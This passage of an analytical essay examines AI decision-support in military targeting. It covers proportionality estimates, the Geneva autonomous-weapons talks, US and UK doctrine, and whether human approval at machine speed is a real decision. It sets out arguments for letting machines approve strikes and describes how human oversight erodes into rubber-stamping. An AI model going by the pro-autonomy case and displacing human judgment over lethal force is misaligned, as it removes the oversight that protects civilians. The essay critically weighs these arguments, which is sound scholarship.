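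Circumstances limit what is feasible. In the launcher case a drone was available, so the staff had to use it. If the only drone were an hour away and missiles were hitting the port every ten minutes, a reasonable commander might act without the video. But the lack of a drone doesn't make the other evidence stronger. If the staff had only the model's flag, with its 15 per cent chance, the commander would still lack adequate grounds to treat the truck as a military target.

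### Whether a proportionality judgment can rest on a computed estimate

Software can estimate how many civilians an attack is likely to kill, which is one side of the proportionality comparison. Suppose it predicts two deaths in the flats beside the truck. The officer needs to know which possible outcomes and assumptions produced that number. It could mean two almost certain deaths, or a one-in-ten chance that the building collapses and kills twenty people. The average is two in both cases, but a smaller bomb might remove most of the risk of collapse and do little to prevent the two almost certain deaths. The estimate may also assume that half the residents are at work, which would be wrong if the war has closed the offices.

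A commander must weigh expected civilian deaths against the military advantage of a strike, and the law sets no fixed ratio between the two. A commander might accept two expected deaths to stop a launcher that is about to fire on a crowded port, but the same number would be excessive for a broken-down launcher with no missiles. An estimate can inform that judgment, but a person still has to decide whether the advantage justifies the deaths.

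Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, accepts that AI-DSS can help protect civilians, but she worries that people will rely too much on numbers when deciding on strikes. Her main example is older than today's AI. The United States and some of its allies have used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", a number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may go ahead without approval from a higher level.

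A defender of the cut-off could answer that it only determines who must approve a strike. With the cut-off at zero, a senior officer would have to approve every strike with any expected civilian deaths, which is stricter than the law requires. That fairly describes its purpose, but the cut-off works only if junior officers still judge each strike below it. With the cut-off at five, the strike on the broken-down launcher would not reach a senior officer, although it would be unlawful.

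Dorsey cites an Israeli operator who told +972 Magazine that forces in Gaza could accept 20 civilian deaths per suspected Hamas member without special permission. "In practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist," he said. This is one anonymous account, and Israel says its analysts check each target independently.

Dorsey also expects "anchoring", in which the first figure people see pulls their later judgment towards it. An officer who starts from an estimate of two might go up to three when she sees washing on the balconies, though without that estimate she might have said eight. Dorsey reports no experiment with commanders, so the size of the effect in targeting remains open. A statistical model can express uncertainty as a range or a probability, so Dorsey goes too far when she writes that algorithmic data processing leaves no room for uncertainty. The more serious problem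 is information missing from the model's data, such as the fact that relatives from a bombed district moved into the flats last week.

Corn's comparison with human sources can serve as a reply to Dorsey, though he wasn't discussing her paper. Planners used casualty tables long before machine learning, and people also anchor on figures that other people give them. A reasonable commander may therefore treat a computed estimate as she would an engineer's, as evidence she can question. Dorsey could accept that much, since she recommends training and safeguards rather than a ban. The disagreement is about whether officers will keep questioning the figures when hundreds arrive in a day.

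### Whether faster analysis raises or lowers the standard

Suppose a target file used to take four hours to prepare and now takes twenty minutes. If the staff still prepare one target every four hours, they have three hours and forty minutes left for each one. They can order new video, call someone who knows the district, or ask a second analyst to look for reasons why the first is wrong. These steps are now feasible, so the duty to do everything feasible requires more of them than before.

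If they prepare twelve targets in the four hours instead, they have no time left for extra checks on any of them. The wording of Article 57 gives little support to a commander who argues that a long queue lowers what is feasible for each target, because the duty applies to every attack, however many there are that day. Shorter checks may be reasonable when the enemy sets the deadline, as when a launcher crew is about to fire. But a force that plans to strike 1,000 targets a day has chosen its own workload, and it would be strange if that choice reduced its duty towards the families in the flats.

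No treaty expressly settles this point. A government at war could also argue that destroying the enemy's missiles in one day, before they can be fired, saves its own civilians. This is a serious argument for speed, but it is stronger for missile launchers than for targets such as an empty barracks that will still be there next week.

AI may raise the standard in another way, because a commander has to make reasonable use of the information available to her. In Votel's time, a picture of children playing in the yard could sit unseen in an archive, and it would have been hard to blame anyone for missing it. If a short query would now find it, investigators could fairly ask why nobody ran one.

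The pace of a campaign doesn't show how well a force checks its targets. A force facing a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, could still have a reviewer spend half an hour on each. That would take 500 hours of work a day, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts, which a large headquarters could provide. Planners may also have studied many of the targets before the war. Assessing Hegseth's assurance would require knowing how many people reviewed the strikes and for how long, but he gave the senators neither figure in the remarks Lyngaas quotes.

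### Responsibility without a decision

A commander can be responsible for a strike without having decided on it, though officials often treat the responsibility as proof of the decision. A ship's captain answers for a collision that happened while he was asleep. Under the law of war, a commander can be guilty because he should have known of his troops' crimes and failed to prevent them, even if he never ordered any. Rules like these make people careful about what others do in their name, but they don't imply that the person held responsible chose what happened.

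People can also decide on a strike and bear no criminal responsibility for a mistake in it. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. US intelligence staff had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong address for it, and the databases that should have exposed the error still listed the embassy at its old site. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal advised against blaming the aircrew, who had been given the wrong target. It also advised against criminal charges for senior leaders, because officials of another agency had given them the wrong information. The United States later paid compensation.

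The Belgrade case supports the official view in one respect, because nobody caught the wrong address even though no AI was involved. But it weakens the assurance that someone will always answer for a strike. If an officer reasonably trusts an output that turns out to be wrong, her state may owe reparation even though no individual has committed a crime.

One way to tell whether the officer made a decision about the truck is to ask whether different facts would have changed her answer. If she would have refused had the video shown the arm of a crane under the tarpaulin, then her approval depended on what was in the yard. Another officer might approve whatever the software ranks in the top ten, even if the video showed a crane. That officer would be just as responsible, but she would have decided to trust the ranking without making a decision about this truck.

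Defenders can answer that a commander who trusts an experienced staff also makes a general decision, and that armies couldn't function otherwise. This is a good reply, but software differs from a staff. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so the targeting officer who nominates the truck has his own legal duties, and his commander can ask for his reasons. A vision model has no legal duties and produces a score without reasons she could examine. It will also repeat the same mistake in every yard with a similar crane, whereas fifty analysts probably wouldn't all make it. General trust in software therefore requires more advance testing than general trust in a staff.

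### The Geneva talks and the definition of an autonomous weapon

For more than a decade, governments have argued in Geneva over whether existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. The talks fall under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal.

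On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted a "set of elements of an instrument" after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The phrase leaves open whether the instrument will be a treaty. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, listed the elements at a preparatory meeting a week later, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The elements define the weapons, confirm that the law of war applies to them, require human judgment and control, and include measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

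Several governments had wanted a stronger text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it. The final version no longer mentions ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The United States sought flexibility on human judgment in particular, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript of the closing session.

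Under the agreed definition, a lethal autonomous weapon system is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The software in the launcher case doesn't meet this definition because an officer had to approve the strike. SIPRI concluded that the definition in an earlier draft would not cover AI-DSS either.

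The international lawyer Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording may bring some decision support back in. Earlier drafts spoke of a "functionally integrated" combination, which Sari takes to cover only parts that the weapon needs in order to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would be outside, because the battery can fire without it. Parts that merely operate together can be much more loosely connected. In a network where one sensor may find a target today and another tomorrow, the new wording could cover either sensor because it is capable of contributing. The chair said that the new phrase means the same as the old one, but Sari doubts it.

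If Sari is right, a program like Maven's vision model could count as part of an autonomous weapon once its detections can go straight to a drone that attacks without approval. States might then have to give the program the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. But his reading applies only if the combination includes an autonomous weapon, so software that only shows its results to an officer remains outside the definition, however much it influences what she approves.

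### The November 2026 Review Conference

By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules. Austria told the preparatory meeting that another mandate only to discuss the subject would resolve nothing. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed such negotiations before the November conference. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting states, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

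The ICRC also wanted a treaty, one that went beyond existing law. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called for banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus carrying soldiers in the morning may be a lawful target then, but may be carrying commuters by the time the weapon finds it.

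Russia holds that existing law applies in full and sees no convincing case for new restrictions. Its delegate told the United Nations meeting that human control matters but that each state should choose its own methods. The United States also prefers national guidelines, and Israel joined both in opposing binding rules. China and the United Kingdom were less clearly on either side, and both asked for a new mandate that all parties could accept.

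The conference ended after four in the morning on Saturday, 21 November. Diplomats told InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) that some formal sessions had been cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure. The parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the group will "develop" an instrument because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". According to Anews, the group is to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026 and the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

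The two sides in Geneva disagreed about weapons that attack without anyone's approval. Even a binding treaty based on the September definition would have left most AI decision-support systems under the 1977 rules and the reasonable-commander standard. Dorsey therefore wants governments to extend their talks to decision support, and suggests the First Committee of the UN General Assembly as one venue. Anews reports that in October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution there calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The committee can decide by majority vote, so no single government could block a similar call on decision support.

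## The view that faster machines should take over more of the decision

Although the official view is that the officer at the end of the process matters because she decides, some soldiers and officials think she holds up everything else. An Israeli intelligence commander made this claim in *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book he signed "Brigadier General Y.S.". *The Kill Chain on Your Energy Bill*, from The Rational Forum, a blog hostile to such systems, summarises his argument that people are a bottleneck because a modern war produces more targeting data than they can take in, whereas a machine could generate "tens of thousands of targets". The blog identifies him as the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service. Even in its account, he left the decision to attack to people.

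A complaint about a bottleneck therefore doesn't show that machines should approve strikes. That conclusion needs a longer argument:

1. Machines process more data than people can, and do it faster.
2. The side that completes its decisions first gains an advantage.
3. Once machines do the analysis, the remaining human step sets the pace of the whole process.
4. A force should not accept a delay that does nothing to improve its decisions.
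5. So where a machine performs at least as well as a person, the force should remove the human step or keep it for exceptions.

The first three premises are empirical, and evidence from trials, exercises and wars can support or refute them. The fourth is a value judgment. Someone who thinks a person should approve every killing, even if that approval never changes the outcome, will reject it whatever the trials show. The phrase "at least as well" in the conclusion involves both kinds of claim. Testers can count missed launchers and mistaken strikes, but deciding how many missed launchers are as bad as one bombed family requires a value judgment.

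The conclusion also rests on a comparison between software and officers working alone, when the relevant comparison is between software with a reviewer and software without one. Suppose a force has 1,000 nominations to judge. Officers working alone would get 80 wrong, and the software alone would get 50 wrong. If a reviewer catches 20 of the software's mistakes, the two together get 30 wrong. Removing her would then add 20 mistakes, even though the software is more accurate than officers working alone. A full comparison would also count the good recommendations she wrongly refuses and the time she takes.

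### Boyd's loop

Most people who believe the second premise got it, directly or indirectly, from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and military theorist. Boyd described fighting as a loop. A pilot observes what is happening, orients himself by making sense of it, decides what to do and acts. His action changes the situation, so he has to observe again. If his opponent completes the loop faster, the pilot keeps responding to a situation that no longer exists, and his actions fit the real one less and less.

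Boyd's favourite example was the Korean War. The Soviet-built MiG-15 could outclimb the American F-86, but the F-86 gave its pilot a better view and let him switch manoeuvres more quickly. Boyd thought this helped explain why the Americans won so many of the fights.

In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* (2026), the head of the British armed forces draws on Boyd to argue for AI. He says many current models could speed up the military decision cycle to "machine speed" and remove many human biases, and he expects the side that adopts technology faster to win. He gives the example of Ukraine, which moved and hid its air defences in the days before Russia invaded in 2022. He thinks that with a tool like the one US forces used against Iran, Russia might have found them and changed the course of the war. This is plausible, but it supports only the first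 two premises, because Russia's problem in his example was finding the air defences, and nothing in the example suggests that Russian officers were too slow to approve strikes.

Boyd's own theory only partly supports the case for automation. In a late version of his diagram, he drew an arrow from orientation straight to action, because practised people often act without a separate decision. An advocate of automation could cite that arrow. But Boyd cared most about orientation, and he admired commanders who won by deceiving and confusing the enemy. If an enemy learns which shapes and signals a vision model classifies as a launcher, he can put out decoys, and a faster system will just attack more of them.

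*Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a study for the London defence institute RUSI, defines "decision advantage" as making more and better decisions than the enemy at a faster rate. Under this definition, a force could double its rate of decisions and still lose the advantage if their quality fell far enough.

### When the human step sets the pace

The third premise is partly arithmetic. Suppose the officer spends ten minutes reviewing the target file from the earlier example, which used to need four hours of preparation and now needs twenty minutes. Her review has grown from 4 per cent of the total time to a third. If better software cuts preparation to two minutes, her review will take ten of the twelve minutes, and no further improvement in the software can bring the total below ten.

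A force can process more targets by adding reviewers. Ten officers can review sixty files an hour if one can review six, but each file still takes just as long. The case for giving machines more of the decision is therefore strongest when the target will disappear or kill somebody before an officer can finish a careful review. Missile defence is the established example. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, notes that automatic air defences, which react faster than an operator, have been in service for more than 20 years, and it cites an estimate that 89 countries use them.

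The truck beside the flats was less urgent than an incoming missile, and the jet needed up to twenty minutes to strike the truck. The officer could have sent the jet at once and finished her ten-minute review while it was in the air, without delaying the strike. In many strikes, the flight time determines how soon the target can be hit.

Some of the human delay also comes from passing a file up through several layers of command, rather than from one person's reading speed. UK Defence Journal reports that Tollast and colleagues expect authority for most strikes in a large war to pass to mid-level or even junior commanders. They add that ministers would then bear the political consequences of actions they didn't control. Delegation is risky because a junior officer has fewer advisers, but it can save a good deal of time and still leave a person to judge each target.

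Some ambitions far exceed what delegation could achieve. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* cites an estimate that AI could let small army teams make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If one team made all 1,000 one at a time, it would have 3.6 seconds for each on average.

### Enemies who will not wait

Officials often add that enemies will automate regardless of what others do. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) quotes a British defence official who expects that enemies "won't care" whether a person approves each step. British officials were then considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets. Some practitioners whom Tollast and colleagues interviewed similarly thought that legal and ethical safeguards would slow British forces down while their enemies felt free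 to ignore such safeguards.

The argument has the structure of an arms race. Each side could gain a lead by dropping human approval first, and each fears that the other will. If both drop it, neither has a lead, and both probably make more mistaken strikes than if they had kept it. So the argument supports an agreement to keep approval at least as well as it supports automation, provided each side can check that the other complies. Satellites can count missile silos, but compliance with this agreement would be very hard to check because nobody outside a headquarters can see whether an officer read a file before the order went out.

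Under Article 51(8) of Additional Protocol I, one side's violations of the law do not release the other from its obligations to civilians, including the duty to take precautions. An official therefore can't cite the enemy's behaviour as a reason to verify targets less carefully, but could still cite it as a reason to drop a step that the law doesn't explicitly require, such as, arguably, human approval of each strike.

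Semafor reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts them off from their pilots. No person can take part in the decision at that point, so the force must either let the machine decide or lose the drone. This is a better argument for autonomy than speed is, but it doesn't apply to a headquarters where an officer can read the target nomination on her screen.

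### Arkin's argument from fear and anger

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had a different reason for giving machines more of the decision. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that machines might obey the rules of war better than soldiers do. A soldier who thinks he is about to die may shoot at a shape in a doorway. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can make it wait until it has identified the shape. It also won't seek revenge for a dead friend. Arkin cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which about one in ten reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property without need. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report it.

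He also mentioned the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The crew believed that the aircraft was descending towards them to attack, although their ship's computers showed it climbing. Under stress, they had interpreted the data to fit the attack they expected.

Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a component that sits between the program that proposes to fire and the robot's weapon. It allows a shot only if the robot's orders call for an attack on that kind of target and no rule in its memory forbids the attack. It also estimates the harm to civilians and blocks the attack if that harm would be out of proportion to the target's military value.

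In the launcher case, such a governor would check that trucks of this type are on the list of permitted targets, that the yard is outside every no-strike zone, and that the expected deaths are acceptable. But nobody had put the flats on the no-strike list, so a governor that relied on the same database as the rest of the platform would apply its rules correctly to inaccurate data.

Arkin offered his claim as a hypothesis for research. It requires only that robots do better than the soldiers they replace, which is a fair standard, and he later favoured a moratorium on such weapons until machines could meet it. But he was thinking of soldiers under fire, and an officer who approves strikes from a distant headquarters is seldom afraid for her life. She may well be angry after a day of losses, or tired. In November 2026 the head of the Royal Air Force, Sir Harv Smyth, said that AI is not mentally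 exhausted at the end of a ten-hour mission, the Telegraph reported. He added that it would not replace responsibility for military decisions.

### The US targeting doctrine of April 2026

American policy has moved some way towards the speed argument. The Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the text, which is unclassified but not public, and NDTV carried its report. A new chapter on the future contrasts today's practice, in which a human initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

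The same document warns that the military must avoid "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". Relying on AI exclusively raises serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for clear ethical guidelines, but the doctrine doesn't supply them. An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting adds that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications". Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area.

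Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That statement is about the present, so it doesn't conflict with a chapter about the future. It also covers only decisions that count as "critical". Approving the strike on the truck is surely critical, but choosing which of several yards a drone should film might not be, even though that choice can determine which targets an officer ever sees. The chapter doesn't authorise any weapon, because autonomous weapons still have to pass the reviews that Directive 3000.09 requires.

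### Britain's Digital Targeting Web

Britain is building something similar to what the American chapter describes, or at least its infrastructure. The Digital Targeting Web will link sensors, the people who decide, and weapons across all the armed forces. According to RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, the government has pledged more than a billion pounds and promised a first usable version in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. By 2030 it should let British forces complete the cycle "at a pace that overwhelms adversaries".

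The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), a list of problems for industry to solve, includes "Assume automation; prove trust" among its guiding principles. Slides released in November 2026 and reported on by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism describe the targeting web as "autonomous by default, human by exception". However, the Challenge Book's section on decision support states that "Humans need to remain in the loop" and requires AI to operate within the legal framework for targeting.

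These statements can all be true if "autonomous by default" refers to moving data and directing sensors. Dstl, the ministry's science laboratory, has already developed algorithms that create and allocate tasks for surveillance sensors as targets or sensors become available. The phrase would mean something very different if it covered approving strikes. Tollast and colleagues describe how easily one could lead to the other. A drone flies to a spot that a satellite has flagged, confirms a target with its own software and sends the coordinates directly to an artillery unit. Each step could be described as data processing, but no person takes part in the attack before the coordinates reach the guns.

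The ministry's general policy is to keep "context-appropriate" human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Drone Wars UK, which campaigns on military drones, told Computer Weekly that the ministry's claims about AI weapons are "vague to the point of meaninglessness". That is harsh, but the policy doesn't specify which contexts require approval and which require only monitoring, and this is the most important question. The policy may not even apply to the web, since it covers weapons and POST describes the web as a decision support system for human operators.

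Project Asgard is an army system for finding and attacking targets at longer range. It will feed into the targeting web, and the army took a prototype to an exercise in Estonia in 2025. Insiders did not rule out letting its AI operate independently if ethical and legal considerations changed, according to a report quoted in Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*.

The project team also wants "assurance, legalities, ethics and security" to "accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues reply that safeguards are extra steps, so they can't speed up a targeting cycle, just as friction can't speed up a moving object. That is true compared with having no safeguard, but a safeguard that runs in a second can replace one that took an hour. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that software might check each target against public maps and flag anomalies for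 a person to examine. This could save time and catch errors such as an out-of-date database entry. The danger is that a force treats the quick check as a replacement for a slower one that looked for different mistakes.

### Faster strikes and the outcome of a campaign

Automation may not help to win a war even if it makes every strike faster. Tollast and colleagues warn that fast, decentralised targeting without coordination could wear an enemy down without defeating him. For example, one Russian army has 170 drone crews whose radio signals give away their positions, so local units could spend all day hunting them. But there is some evidence from Ukraine that this draws reconnaissance away from supply depots, and destroying the drones at a depot, or the railway that brings them forward, might achieve more than chasing the crews.

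Ammunition is another limit. Tollast and colleagues mention a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. A force with that many targets and 300 missiles a day would have ten targets for every missile. It would then gain more from choosing better among those targets than from finding more, and choosing well takes the kind of discussion between staffs that automation is meant to shorten. Tollast and colleagues observe that the campaigns in Gaza and against Iran were historic in speed and scale, but that neither can yet be considered a strategic victory.

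A defender of speed can fairly answer that slower strikes wouldn't have won those wars either, and that if a government picks an aim bombing can't achieve, the aim is at fault. This answer supports a weaker version of the second premise, that speed helps in particular fights, such as a duel between artillery batteries. But it gives no general reason to remove people from a process that directs most of its missiles at fixed targets.

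### Two fast systems facing each other

Boyd's loop describes one side that speeds up while the other stays slow. A conflict between two automated sides could unfold quite differently. POST cites a 2025 United Nations report, which raised concerns that AI could accelerate crises and lower the threshold for conflict.

On 6 May 2010, for example, American share prices plunged within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Each program had worked more or less as its owner intended. The Chicago exchange's software then halted trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The pause helped because it gave people and programs time to detect that prices made no sense.

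Two hostile armies have no equivalent of a stock exchange that can halt trading. Suppose one side's software classifies a burst of radar activity as preparation for an attack and strikes the radar. The other side's software classifies that strike as the start of an offensive and hits the airfield it came from. Officers on either side might have called a superior or waited ten minutes, and in that time the first alarm could have turned out to be false. The delay that looks useless in the fourth premise would have had some value here, even if the officers were no better than the software at identifying radars.

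This objection applies mainly to the beginning of a war and to targets that might widen it, such as another country's territory or a national command post. Two armies that have been shelling each other for a year are unlikely to escalate because one of them hits a mortar faster. An advocate of speed could therefore accept the objection and add such targets to the exceptions that always go to a person, but would still have to trust the software to recognise them.

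### Calculating and weighing lives

Another objection is that software can calculate the harm from a strike but cannot weigh it as a person does. Software can predict that a strike will kill two people and compare that number with a limit, but a person had to choose the limit, and the software does not understand what it means for two people to die. A text released by the Australian Department of Defence (2024) raises the question of where there is space for ethical deliberation in a fast, data-driven version of Boyd's loop, in which the goal is to avoid excessive deliberation.

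The objection is also relevant to Arkin's argument. Queen Mary's article describes work in which its author and the military ethicist Neil Renic argue that the promise of dispassionate, humane killing can erode moral restraint. A machine that feels no anger also feels no pity. George Orwell recalled that during the Spanish Civil War he didn't shoot an enemy soldier he had in his sights, because the man was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers. The law allowed the shot, so a governor that checks only for forbidden attacks would have allowed it too.

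Arkin's defenders might reply that pity is unreliable, and that for every Orwell there may be a soldier who fires out of hatred. They could add that the officer in the launcher case sees a truck from above and no faces, so she has little occasion for pity. That seems right about many strikes on objects, although she could tell from the washing on the balconies that families lived there. Neither reply addresses the view that a person owes it to those who may die to consider their deaths before ordering the attack. This view is about what killing requires, so evidence that machines make fewer mistakes can't refute it. People who hold it do have to accept that, if the machines really are better, some civilians will die who would otherwise have lived.

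### Reliability and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The speed argument also assumes that testing can show that a machine performs well enough. If software completes 100 test cases without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 cases in a row without a mistake. The cases must also resemble the war in which the machine will be used, and the enemy will try to create conditions that the tests didn't cover.

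NDTV reports that, in its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic insisted the technology isn't yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Britain's Chief of the Defence Staff called the company's model Claude central to US campaign planning in Iran, so Anthropic was not refusing military work, or even work that helps to choose targets.

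Enough successful tests would remove the objection that the models are unreliable, but not the objection that humans should make the final decision in any case. The word "yet" suggests that reliability is much of the concern, at least for autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon's case was mainly about who sets the limits. It wanted suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models. It argued that the law, its own directive and the chain of command already restrict the use of force, and that a private company shouldn't add restrictions that could stop a tool from working during an operation. It can hold this view and still say that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, because a government may refuse to give up an option it has no current plan to use. But the April doctrine makes that option less remote, because it says US forces may one day need completely autonomous systems.

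According to Palantir, other models had replaced Claude on the platform by October. Replacing it didn't settle how reliable a model must be before it acts alone. Whatever testers had learned about Claude's errors doesn't carry over to its successors, which may fail in different cases.

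## The view that approval at machine speed is not a decision

Critics of faster targeting conclude that an officer who approves strikes at the software's pace may not be deciding at all, even though she signs every order, because no officer can keep up with the software. Advocates agree that officers can't keep up, but conclude that machines should do more of the deciding.

The strongest version of the critics' argument starts from the premise that a person decides on a strike only if they understand the grounds for it, have real alternatives, have time to weigh them and are able to refuse. A fast system can remove any of these conditions while still requiring a person to press the approval button. Critics need to show only that a human in the loop can approve a strike without deciding on it, not that this is true of every approval of an AI nomination.

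Writers derive these conditions in different ways. The political theorist Elke Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, draws on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In her account, moral agents must see themselves as moral agents, know enough to foresee the likely outcomes, and reach their choices by a process of their own, without duress or undue influence. Schwarz writes about AI-enabled weapons that still involve a person, and one of her cases is Project Maven.

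In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue that people reviewing the output of decision-support software should be able to judge whether its detections are true, form an informed view of its recommendations, estimate the effects of acting on them, and filter out bad advice. They give three reasons for having a person there: to catch failures, to be accountable and to act as a moral agent. An officer who approves a strike without looking can still be held accountable, but she catches no failures and doesn't act as a moral agent, because she gives no thought to the people the strike might harm. This is why critics aren't satisfied by the official answer that the commander remains responsible.

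### The four conditions in the launcher case

In the original case, the officer read the draft, watched the video, asked the lawyer a question and chose among three options. Many critics could accept that as a decision. Suppose instead that she receives sixty nominations an hour, and the truck is one of them.

To understand the grounds, the officer needs to know what could make the vision model's score wrong, but not the mathematics behind it. Schwarz describes a network that researchers trained to tell wolves from dogs. It had learned to look at the background, because the wolves tended to be on snow and the dogs on grass. If most launchers in the vision model's training pictures stood in walled yards, the model might give a high score to any long truck in a walled yard. The officer would see 0.82 whether the score was based on the vehicle or the yard.

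Her alternatives are artillery, the jet, or a drone to follow the truck until it leaves the flats. If another program has already sent the only drone elsewhere, she can't use the third option, even though it appears on the screen. She can still do nothing, but the draft includes no estimate of what would happen then, so she would be comparing two worked-out plans with an option that hasn't been analysed.

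Suppose she needs one minute to read the draft, two to watch the video, and one to get the lawyer's answer. She could then handle fifteen files an hour. With sixty, she has one minute for each, and she will probably spend it on the draft, because she can't approve anything without knowing what it proposes. She would then skip the video and the lawyer, the two checks that don't depend on the software's summary.

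She can still refuse, but she may have strong personal reasons not to. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an officer who overrides the software can expect personal blame if the override goes wrong, whereas one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the AI. If she refuses and the launcher fires on the port, the log will show her refusal next to a score of 0.82, but if she approves and a family dies, it will show that the score, the radio signals and the depot entry all supported her decision.

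Approval doesn't count as a decision if even one condition is missing. An extra hour wouldn't help an officer whose file contains only the software's own summary.

### How the machine sets the frame

An officer can only weigh what she knows about, and the software determines much of that. Earlier examples showed how a threshold or a ranking can keep her from seeing a truck. Information can also be missing from a file she does see. Amoroso and colleagues use the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's phrase "what you see is all there is" to describe people's habit of building the best story they can from the information in front of them and neglecting what is missing.

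In the launcher case, a hurried officer may take the absence of a no-strike box on the flats to mean that nobody there needs protection, when it shows only that nobody made an entry. The draft's label can also affect how she interprets what she sees, since a tarpaulin looks like camouflage on a truck labelled "launcher" and like rain cover on one labelled "crane". Schwarz cites the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson's work on drone warfare, in which operators interpreted ambiguous information to fit a frame they already had and ignored the gaps.

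Some facts are also hard to turn into data. Schwarz notes that software classifies fixed things such as chairs and birds quite reliably but has more trouble with friendship, enmity and other relations between people. For example, a map can show that two phones spent the night in the same flat, but it can't easily show whether their owners are accomplices or just relatives.

A bill in the US House of Representatives would address part of this problem. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, introduced in July, would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a non-AI source. Fresh drone video that an analyst watches would help and would probably count. But the six-year-old depot entry might also count if a person typed it in, and it would make the truck look more military than it may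 be. The requirement also wouldn't help with a site that the software never flagged.

### Inherent and induced scarcity of time

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a person may have too little time. Time is inherently scarce in nuclear early warning, because a missile usually takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. Some people propose using AI to detect launches sooner, which would give leaders more time to think.

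Amoroso and colleagues doubt that the software would give leaders more time. Officers can't tell from its average accuracy whether a particular alarm is real. It may also make mistakes that no human observer would make, and its reasoning is hard to inspect. Officers would therefore have to check the alarm, which could use up the time gained. If the software saves four minutes and the additional checks take six, leaders have two minutes less. But officers have to check alarms from older sensors too, so only the additional checking reduces the time saved. Amoroso and colleagues offer no measurements of it, so they give a reason to doubt the gain but don't show that there is none.

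Time scarcity is induced when the force itself creates the hurry. Proponents of this view cite Gaza, where, according to anonymous Israeli sources, superiors judged targeting staff by how many targets they produced. A force can create such hurry without ill will. Ten reviewers on eight-hour shifts have 4,800 minutes between them. If nominations rise from 480 a day to 4,800, the time available for each falls from ten minutes to one, even if the enemy has done nothing different.

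In many queues, both the enemy and the officer's headquarters make time short. The truck may drive off or fire again, so the enemy limits the time for that file. Most of the other fifty-nine files might concern depots and barracks that will still be there tomorrow. If those files leave the officer only a minute for the truck, her headquarters has caused the shortage. Asking what the force would lose if a file waited an hour helps distinguish the two causes.

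A government could object that time is always scarce against a fast enemy. Amoroso and colleagues accept that the fear of falling behind is already shaping military strategy. But that general fear doesn't make any particular file urgent. A force that takes the enemy's speed seriously could review the urgent files first and give the others more time.

### Loss of skill and moral attention

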